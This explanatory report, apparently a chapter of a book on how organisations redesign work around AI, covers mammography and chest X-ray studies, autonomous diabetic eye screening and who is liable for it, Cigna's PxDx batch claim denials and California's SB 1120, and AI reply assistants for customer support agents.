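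Extra information should not make a perfectly rational person less accurate, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for errors in how the radiologists updated their beliefs. In simplified form, their model is:

log final odds = b × log strength of the AI's evidence + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

The odds are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that they do not. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. A perfectly rational radiologist would have b and d equal to 1, and would judge the strength of the AI's evidence given what they already knew.

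In the model that fit best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own, an error that Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. On its own, this error would only reduce the benefit of the AI, because even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement.

The other error, which can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, was treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a certain disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30 percent. The AI, responding to the same shadow, puts it at 40 percent. If the AI has picked up nothing that the radiologist missed, the radiologist should stay at 30 percent. But a radiologist who treats the prediction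 as independent evidence would multiply the odds by six, because 40 percent is far above the average of 10 percent. Even at the low weight in the best-fitting model, the radiologist would end up at about 43 percent. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, where a perfectly rational person would on average have lowered them.

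Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, based on the AI's prediction. The choices were the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's time cost $10 per patient and varied the cost of missing a disease. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51 percent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction.

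This is because showing radiologists the AI's prediction rarely beat both the AI alone and the radiologist alone. When the AI was confident that the disease was absent, it was more accurate alone than a radiologist with its help. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have been assigned to a radiologist with AI, so better training might change the result. The calculation also considers one disease at a time and assumes that radiologists would behave the same way if they knew the AI had already sorted their cases.

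MASAI follows this advice only partly. It sorts cases by AI score, but a radiologist reads every mammogram and sees the score. Judging roughly from the analysis of the first 80,000 women, letting the AI clear those with scores of 1 to 7 on its own would save about two-thirds of the readings that remained in the AI group and miss up to six of the 244 cancers that radiologists found in that group. Lång and colleagues note that letting AI read alone also raises unresolved ethical and legal questions.

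### How much of the gain came from the redesign

The redesign may not be the only reason MASAI succeeded where CAD failed, because the software had also improved. Unlike the refund company, which tested four arrangements, MASAI compared only new software in a redesigned process with the old process without AI. It had no group in which AI merely assisted two radiologists, so its results can't separate the effect of the redesign from that of the software. Other studies cover the missing combinations, though in different countries and with weaker designs.

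A Korean study, AI-STREAM, tested newer software in an unchanged process. A single radiologist read each mammogram with help from AI, much as American radiologists had done with CAD. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the detection rate was 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, a 13.8 percent increase, with no significant change in recalls. So adding AI without redesigning the process can work in breast screening, and poor software probably explains much of what went wrong with CAD.

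An English trial instead put the older software into a redesigned process. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, assigned 31,057 women to double reading, to reading by one radiologist with CAD, or to both. The two methods found virtually the same number of cancers. Even the older software could apparently replace a second reader without an obvious loss of detection, although Lång and colleagues point out that CAD increased false alarms and costs elsewhere.

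The most informative comparison for MASAI is a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues discuss, in which newer AI assisted two radiologists. On ordinary mammograms alone, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase similar to MASAI's in the same age group. The radiologists recalled somewhat more women, and they did no less reading because both still had the same number of mammograms to read. The control group consisted of matched women from earlier years, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized one. But it suggests that MASAI's extra detection may have come largely from the software, while the redesign reduced the reading.

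The ScreenTrustCAD study in Sweden came closer to testing several arrangements with the same software, because it compared different ways of reading the same women's mammograms. One radiologist plus AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0 to 9 percent). AI alone found about as many as two radiologists. Adding AI as a third reader also beat ordinary double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The radiologists in that study could not see the AI's results when they made their assessments.

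The redesign may therefore have improved detection too. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's much larger increase could be due to its different software, or to letting radiologists see the scores and marks as they read. The available studies cannot show which explanation is correct. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average effect for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions.

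AI has also entered routine screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers more than 460,000 women in Germany's program. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists there found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled about the same share of women. The same article reports that in Denmark's program, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent, and radiologists did about a third less reading. Neither comparison was randomized, but both suggest that MASAI's results were not limited to one Swedish clinic.

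Lång and colleagues found no sign that the scores made radiologists raise more false alarms, but they warn that radiologists may come to rely on AI too much once studies have shown it to be safe. A 20-month trial could hardly test this risk, which comes with routine use. A radiologist who reads thousands of low-scoring mammograms alone will almost never find a cancer, and there is no second reader to notice if their attention slips.

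## Diabetic eye screening: who is liable and where the patient goes next

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist remained responsible for every decision, even about mammograms that the software scored as low-risk. Some American clinics have gone further in screening for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Their software makes the diagnosis from a photograph of the retina, and no doctor looks at it. Someone still has to be liable if the software misses the disease, and patients with an abnormal or unreadable photograph still have to see a specialist. In Thailand, Google found that unreadable photographs alone can cause a lot of trouble.

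### Google's system in eleven Thai clinics

Retinopathy can cause blindness, but early treatment often prevents this, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60 percent of the country's diabetes patients each year. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients.

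Nurses therefore photographed patients' eyes at local clinics and sent the pictures to specialists elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google researchers, describes the process. Nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist typically replied within one or two weeks. When a photograph looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message and usually had an answer within days. Most nurses felt able to recognize the disease but not to judge how severe it was, so the specialist decided whether the patient needed an examination.

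Google's model could identify signs of retinopathy with more than 90 percent accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes. The researchers installed it in 11 clinics and visited them regularly for eight months. Nurses still took the photographs, but the model read them and recommended on the spot whether to refer the patient. Some nurses had seen doctors dismiss their readings ("They don't believe us," one explained) and looked forward to using the model's results to convince them.

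The clinics were busier and darker than the model's designers had allowed for. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. To keep the model accurate, Google had designed it to reject photographs below a certain quality, and it rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing rejected photographs. The model also ran on remote servers, so a slow internet connection held up the whole queue. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

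Nurses had to tell patients with rejected photographs to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This seriously inconvenienced people who had no car or could not easily miss work, and nurses sometimes believed the rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, worries about the time, cost and travel led some nurses to discourage patients from joining the study. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, adds that false alarms would place the same burdens on patients, plus the stress of a wrong diagnosis. The old process was slow, but a specialist could look at a dark photograph before anyone asked the patient to travel.

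According to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Google then changed the process so that patients with unreadable photographs were no longer referred automatically. Eye specialists instead reviewed the photographs alongside the patients' medical records. Google also worked with local staff on other changes, such as training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases. Okolo argues that the researchers should have learned more about how the clinics already worked before installing the model. However, they had done some fieldwork beforehand, and the study was meant to find such problems while doctors supervised the patients.

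Google also measured the model's accuracy in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional retina specialists reread every image as a safeguard. The model caught 91.4 percent of vision-threatening cases, while the specialists caught 84.8 percent. Both correctly cleared about 95 percent of the other patients. Rereading the images still made sense for a new system, because a specialist may catch a case that the model misses, but a program that kept doing it would save no specialist time.

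High accuracy also did not solve the problem of unreadable images. In the Thai study, between 8 and 39 percent of images fell below the model's quality thresholds, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician. The sites referred 31.5 percent of patients to a specialist, including those with retinopathy, unreadable images or poor eyesight.

Google has since licensed the model to companies in India and Thailand. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* reports more than 600,000 screenings worldwide and a target of 6 million more over ten years, at no cost to patients. The company's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* lists the belief that AI fits easily into existing workflows as a myth, and mentions that clinics also adjusted their scheduling and patient education.

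### Diagnosis without a doctor

In the United States, a primary care doctor typically refers a patient with diabetes to an eye specialist, and many patients never go. Michael Abramoff, an eye specialist at the University of Iowa, developed IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to address this problem. He cited studies in which only 15 to 50 percent of patients who need the exam get it, according to Robeznieks in *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*, published by the American Medical Association (AMA). Retinal Physician puts the figure at just under two-thirds. Abramoff's company, now called Digital Diagnostics, moved the exam to the clinics where doctors already treat diabetes. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the system, the first in any medical specialty to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image.

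The system does not need a skilled photographer. At one hospital, operators took an online course and then had hands-on training by remote link. The software guides the operator and prompts them to retake any photograph that is too poor to read. After three failed attempts, it reports that the image quality is insufficient. Otherwise, it reports within a minute either that disease is present and the patient should see a specialist, or that disease is absent and the patient should return in 12 months. The clinic's record system can book the specialist appointment automatically after an abnormal result.

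An unreadable photograph does less harm here than it did in Thailand. An American patient whose photograph can't be read can go to an eye specialist, which is what the doctor would have recommended anyway. The Thai patients had to make a trip they might have avoided under the old process.

The FDA based its decision on Abramoff's trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The system caught 87.2 percent of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the others. It could read the images of 96.1 percent of patients, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. Suppose that 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy. At these rates, the system would find 174 of them, wrongly report that the other 26 did not have it, and send 74 patients without it to a specialist.

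### Who pays for a missed case

Those 26 patients are why a primary care doctor would refuse the tool if liability stayed with the doctor. When a doctor refers a patient to an eye specialist, the specialist is responsible for the diagnosis. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts consider the doctor responsible when the doctor uses AI as an assistant and confirms or rejects its suggestion. But primary care doctors generally aren't trained to read retinal photographs, so they could not tell which reports were wrong. They would have to send every photograph to a specialist, which would bring back the delay, or sign the reports and take on a new risk.

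Digital Diagnostics therefore accepts liability for the diagnosis. In Robeznieks's *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, Abramoff argues that these doctors are outsourcing the decision to the AI, so its creator should be liable for its performance. The company's page for *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, includes this liability in the definition of autonomous medical AI. The AMA has adopted the same position, but its policies are not law. A patient can still sue the doctor, and the contract between the clinic and the company then helps determine who pays. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the arrangement "innovative but exceptional".

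One advantage is that the developer, which can improve the software, also pays for its missed diagnoses. But the patient, the insurer and the eye clinic bear most of the cost of a false alarm, so a developer might have reason to make the software too cautious. A developer can also accept liability more easily for software with one task, three possible results and a measured error rate than for an LLM agent that handles whatever it is given.

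The clinic can still be liable. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, the developer of an autonomous tool is liable when the clinic uses it correctly. A clinic could therefore be liable if its staff mixed up two patients' photographs or never told a patient about an abnormal result. It also has to choose the right patients. The FDA's authorization covers people aged 22 and over, and researchers have validated the system only for patients without symptoms or a history of diabetic eye disease. According to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a provider who uses a device outside its authorization can be legally responsible for the harm.

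The contract can narrow the developer's promise further. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, note that developers may cap their total liability to a hospital, or require the hospital to cover them when its staff are at fault. Saenz and colleagues, who include Abramoff, expect courts to favor doctors who follow a rigorously validated system, but a doctor who ignores a correct recommendation could be liable for the harm. They add that only lawsuits will settle these questions.

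### What the randomized trials measured

Abramoff is also an author of both main randomized trials of the system in use. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) tested whether the system could save specialists' time. They chose a hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, where patients arrive without appointments, in far greater numbers than its three retina specialists can see. They randomly assigned 105 clinic days, 51 to the new process and 54 to the old one.

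All 993 participants in the Bangladesh trial had the AI exam. On control days, they all then saw a specialist. On the other days, only those with unreadable images or disease detected by the AI saw a specialist, and the rest went home. Because the software was the same on both kinds of day, the difference in results comes from using its output to decide where patients went next. MASAI could not separate the effect of the process from that of the software. However, the Bangladesh trial did not test the AI as an aid to the specialist's own diagnosis.

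The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour under the new process and 1.14 under the old one, an increase of 40 percent. The specialists themselves worked no faster. The trial's totals show that they saw about 1.12 of these patients an hour under both processes. The gain came from the 331 patients who went home after the AI exam. When specialists work at the same speed, the gain is simply:

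productivity with AI ÷ productivity without AI = 1 ÷ (1 − share of patients who need no specialist)

In the trial, 331 of 1,189 patients with diabetes (28 percent) needed no specialist, so there were 1.39 patients for each one who needed a specialist. The gain would be larger in a clinic where more patients were eligible for the AI exam or fewer had diabetic eye disease.

Some of the work may only have moved to operators and later visits, neither of which the productivity figure counts. The exam took about ten minutes of an operator's time. As a precaution, the researchers advised patients whom the AI had cleared to have a general eye exam within three months instead of the usual twelve. The specialists saw sicker patients under the new process but did not schedule more treatments per day (0.61 against 0.70, a difference that chance could explain). Judged against human graders, the AI caught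 93.9 percent of cases and correctly cleared 84.0 percent of the other patients.

The other trial, ACCESS, dealt with the American problem of patients who never get the exam. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to an AI exam at their diabetes clinic or to a referral to an eye specialist. All 81 patients in the AI group completed the exam. In the referral group, only 18 of 82 (22 percent) did so within six months, even though staff had explained why it mattered. The redesign was meant to spare patients a second trip, so it is hardly surprising that everyone in the AI group completed an exam offered at a clinic they were already visiting.

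The trial's evidence on follow-up is weaker. Of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result, 16 (64 percent) saw a specialist, and Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22 percent in the referral group. But the 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease, while staff had only advised the others to get checked. Wolf and colleagues also cite a randomized trial with a fairer comparison, in which follow-up was 30 percent higher when patients got an AI result immediately than when they waited three to five days for one.

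Many of those 25 patients may not have needed to see the specialist. A retina specialist who reviewed the images estimated that the AI detected every case but gave a correct normal result to only 78.9 percent of healthy patients. If that review covered all 81 patients, about 15 of the 25 abnormal results were false alarms. The FDA had not cleared the system for patients this young, so an ordinary clinic that copied the trial might not be able to rely on the developer's acceptance of liability.

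### Payment and adoption

Clinics also need to be paid for the exam. In *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues (2022) argue that payment greatly influences whether clinics adopt medical AI, and disclose that Abràmoff sells it. American clinics bill insurers using a list of codes that the American Medical Association maintains. The association added code 92229 for retinal exams that software reads without a doctor. Medicare began paying for these exams nationally in 2021, and private insurers followed.

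The same article proposes a way to set the price. Insurers would spend no more in total than they do now, but every patient would get the exam:

price of an AI exam = price of a specialist's exam × share of patients who now get one

In the article on IDx-DR's early rollout, Robeznieks reports that a specialist's exam costs $220 and an IDx-DR exam costs $30 to $50. If a quarter of patients now get the specialist's exam, the formula sets the price of the AI exam at $55, just above that range. The price has to cover the developer's liability as well as its research, so the clinic and the insurer indirectly pay for the protection. The formula leaves out the cost of follow-up care, including specialist visits after false alarms.

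About 20 organizations used IDx-DR soon after its launch. The company now reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. That count does not show how many of the more than 30 million Americans with diabetes are tested there. *Planning an artificial intelligence diabetic retinopathy screening program* describes adoption of AI eye screening as slow. Settling liability and creating a billing code probably helped, but they were not enough for wide adoption.

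Retinal Physician lists several remaining obstacles, including connections to medical records, operator training, image quality and sustainable payment. Image quality can be much worse in ordinary practice than in a trial. In a study reported by MDedge, 42.5 percent of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care clinics were unreadable, compared with 14.5 percent at specialty clinics with a trained photographer. LumineticsCore may do better because it guides the operator, but a clinic that gets many unreadable photographs will still refer many of its patients.

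England reached far more patients without AI. Its national program, which began in 2003, screened 2.2 million people in 2017–18, or 82.7 percent of those it invited, with trained staff reading the photographs. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among England's working-age adults. Researchers have since tested eight AI systems as first readers of the program's images, with people grading every image the software flags and a sample of those it clears. They estimate that the best system would cut the human graders' caseload by 77 percent and the worst by only 26 percent. The United States has no national program of this kind, so LumineticsCore reaches only patients whose clinic has bought it.

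## Health insurance claims: approval without review

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, signed hundreds of thousands of decisions that a computer had in effect already made, according to former employees. The system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), determines whether Cigna pays for certain routine tests and treatments. Doctors approved every denial but apparently checked very little. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, described the system in March 2023 with The Capitol Forum, using internal records and interviews with former Cigna officials.

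### How PxDx denied claims

PxDx is a simple matching rule, not an LLM. Cigna listed tests and procedures, along with the diagnoses that justified each one. When a clinic bills for a listed test, the software compares the diagnosis code on the bill with the list. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. According to the former employees, the directors signed denials of these claims in batches without opening any patient's file.

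Normally, a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. This can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to find it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. Its PxDx system made it affordable to deny small claims. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system, which can reveal nerve damage, without looking at the patient's file. It added the test to the PxDx list after its staff estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Nobody had reviewed these claims closely before, but whoever funded the health plan had paid for any mistakes, whereas now the patient or the clinic might have to.

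Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether, according to company records obtained by ProPublica. One director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. Spending even one minute on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 5,000 hours, or roughly 15 doctors working full time for the two months.

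One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor ordered a vitamin D test because he had bone pain. The test confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill in a letter signed by Dopke. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

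RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* points out that ProPublica did not report which diagnosis codes van Terheyden's doctor had submitted, so the fault could have been in the doctor's coding instead of Cigna's list. Either way, someone had to read the record to correct the mistake.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) called the press coverage inaccurate and said that PxDx speeds up payments to doctors. It said that it uses the system for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through it. According to Cigna, the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and a clinic can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with a corrected code. Clinics in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied test. Cigna also said that savings go to the employers and other clients who fund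 the plans, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

Several of these points are strong. Rules that tie a test to certain diagnoses are common, and RACmonitor notes that Medicare has them too. ProPublica reported that Medicare's automatic system rejects claims for wrong coding but not on medical grounds. Cigna replied that Medicare does deny claims that lack an appropriate diagnosis code, and gives the doctor no chance to discuss the decision with another doctor. Cigna also complained that ProPublica had accused it of denying care. ProPublica answered in a follow-up article that its story did not say this and had quoted Cigna's statement that the denials concerned payment.

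The 94 percent figure is compatible with ProPublica's numbers. If it held during those two months, the 300,000 denials were 6 percent of about 5 million claims. But the figure does not show how many denials were correct, and neither Cigna nor ProPublica gives that number. Appeals would not reveal it either, because Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal. A patient may well pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of appealing.

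### The lawsuits

In July 2023 patients sued Cigna in California and asked to represent everyone whose claims it had denied through PxDx. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors used PxDx.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that the plain language of the plans does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". When ruling on a motion to dismiss, however, a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

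Cigna won other parts of the same ruling. The judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to coverage. He also found that three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first named plaintiff, had no claim over PxDx. Cigna had presented evidence that their denials never went through the system, and the three patients had no evidence that they did.

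In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether services are medically necessary. A fixed matching rule is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though Cigna is right that it involves no machine learning. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before they approved a denial.

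Nobody has yet tested these statements at trial. One of the three remaining patients dropped out in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the two sides reported in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed October 29, 2026 as the date for the patients' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027. Another group of patients is suing Cigna in Connecticut over PxDx, and the two cases share witnesses.

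### What a reviewer needs

A doctor's approval is a real check only if the doctor would tend to refuse it in the right cases. To do that, the doctor needs enough time to form a judgment, information the software has not already used, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing.

If ProPublica's figures are correct, Cigna's medical directors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too little time to compare a patient's circumstances with a coverage policy. The average could include a few careful reviews among many instant ones, but the former doctors' accounts do not suggest this.

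The lack of independent information may be the bigger problem, because it remains even if Cigna's account is accurate. The software has already compared the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy. A director who repeats the comparison might catch a software mistake, but would usually reach the same answer. To find out whether the diagnosis code misrepresents the patient's condition, the director needs the medical record or a conversation with the patient's doctor. Similarly, radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment became more accurate when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked.

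The directors had at least formal authority to refuse. ProPublica did not report that Cigna punished anyone for refusing, and Cigna denies giving directors any incentive to deny claims. But directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, and stopping to investigate a claim would presumably have slowed them down. How often directors refused to sign is unknown, because the spreadsheet ProPublica saw listed only denials.

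Spending more time and consulting more records would have made each denial more expensive and defeated much of the purpose of PxDx. Muney, the former pediatrician who led its development, told ProPublica that manual review would require many more medical directors and add to the cost of medicine. His objection is reasonable for a $350 test. Ford solved a similar problem by preventing mismatches instead of paying clerks to investigate them. An insurer could likewise check the codes when a doctor orders the test, and ask for a correction or a reason while the doctor still remembers the patient. Directors could then spend their time on claims still in dispute.

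### The evidence on people as reviewers

Better conditions help, but they do not guarantee good reviews. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did beat people working alone, but people often made the AI's results worse.

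Combining people with AI hurt performance on decisions, such as classifying an image or forecasting demand. Results were better for creating things, such as text, but only about a tenth of them came from such tasks. Combining the two also tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better, perhaps because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Deciding whether to pay a claim is the less promising kind of task. But few of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work, so they are better evidence about adding AI to a decision than about redesigning a process.

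One reason reviewers fail is automation bias, which leads people to miss problems the machine did not flag or to follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. However, reviewers can also err in the opposite direction, as the chest radiologists did when they gave the AI too little weight. Automation bias is also a poor explanation for the PxDx denials, because Cigna's directors never opened the files and so never saw the evidence in them.

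The same problem arises with LLMs, whose advice comes with fluent reasons. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for the others, even though all 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

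A reviewer who cannot catch errors may still get the blame for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) compares such a person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, which made the autopilot disconnect. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, suddenly had to take over, and they received much of the public blame.

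Cigna's directors only partly fit this description. Other people had designed the system, but Dopke's name was on van Terheyden's letter, and ProPublica published the names and totals of three directors. Unlike the pilots, however, the directors had no emergency to deal with and must have known that the files were unopened. The patients have also sued the company rather than its doctors.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee government algorithms, such as those that help decide who gets welfare benefits or bail. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies can therefore make matters worse, because they give officials a reason to adopt a flawed algorithm and someone else to blame when it fails. Green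 proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public then have a chance to review its case. An insurer could meet the same standard by testing whether its medical directors catch wrong denials before it relies on them to do so.

### SB 1120 and later state laws

California instead strengthened the requirement for a human decision. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), signed that September, applies to health plans and insurers that use AI, an algorithm "or other software tool" to review medical necessity, including after treatment. It would therefore cover a matching rule like PxDx, whatever Cigna calls it. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision.

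Supporters quoted by the California State Senate argued that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's medical history and can make wrong or biased decisions. Accountability is another good argument for involving a doctor, who has a license to lose and can explain a decision to a colleague. When an insurer denies a claim, the law requires its written notice to the patient's doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This gives the patient's doctor a way to challenge the denial, provided the person who answers has read the file and can change the decision.

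The requirement for a licensed professional predates SB 1120, and the patients suing Cigna had relied on it in their complaint before the governor signed the bill. By itself, it does little to prevent rubber-stamping, because Cigna's directors were doctors too. SB 1120 also specifies what the professional must consider. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), this includes the recommendation of the patient's doctor, the patient's clinical history "as applicable", and individual circumstances. A director who signed a batch of denials without opening a file would have trouble showing that they had considered these things.

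SB 1120 sets a loose standard for what information a review must consider, but no minimum time for the review. Its only time limits are maximums, such as five business days for most decisions before or during treatment and 30 days for a review afterwards. It does not limit how many claims a doctor can decide in an hour, or stop an insurer from ranking its doctors by speed. The law firm Reed Smith (2024) calls it "both prescriptive and vague", and notes that it goes further than federal guidance for private Medicare plans, which allows AI to assist as long as professionals are involved in decisions about medical necessity. Regulators can inspect the software and fine insurers that break the rules, but they would need records of what each doctor opened, and for how long, to prove that a review was a formality.

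Other states have since passed similar laws. Arizona's House Bill 2175 (2025) requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas's Senate Bill 815 (2025) prohibits automated systems from making such denials "wholly or partly". Arizona's law comes closer to describing a real check, but neither law sets a minimum review time. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire a company such as Cigna only to administer the plan, because federal law governs those plans.

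## Customer service: assisting staff, replacing staff and handing over to a person

According to former employees, Cigna's medical directors signed denials without reading the records needed to judge them. Support agents who get suggested replies from AI are better able to judge what they approve, because they have already read the customer's message and have to answer it anyway. An AI assistant can therefore work well in customer service without any redesign. Companies have had more trouble when AI answers customers directly, because they then have to decide how many staff to keep and when a person should take over.

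### An assistant for 5,000 support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a Fortune 500 software company as the company introduced an AI assistant. The agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines, used chat to help the owners of small American businesses with technical problems. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time finding out what was wrong.

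The assistant used GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, to suggest replies and link to technical documents. Its developers trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to chats handled by the best agents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could send, edit or ignore. This was drop-in automation because the agents kept the same job and remained responsible for the conversation.

The assistant spread gradually because two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and the budget covered a limited number of agents. In the average team, 5 percent of agents had it in October 2020 and 70 percent in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare agents who had just received it with those still waiting. Managers decided which agents got it first and might have favored stronger ones. But the estimated gain was no smaller when the researchers used the date each team first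 got the assistant instead of each agent's own date.

With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, or 0.30 more than their earlier average of 1.97. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved barely changed. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved most, by about 30 percent. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

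The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. They also followed the suggestions more closely over time, even though this made their work a little worse. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, also found signs that an assistant can disrupt top performers' workflows.

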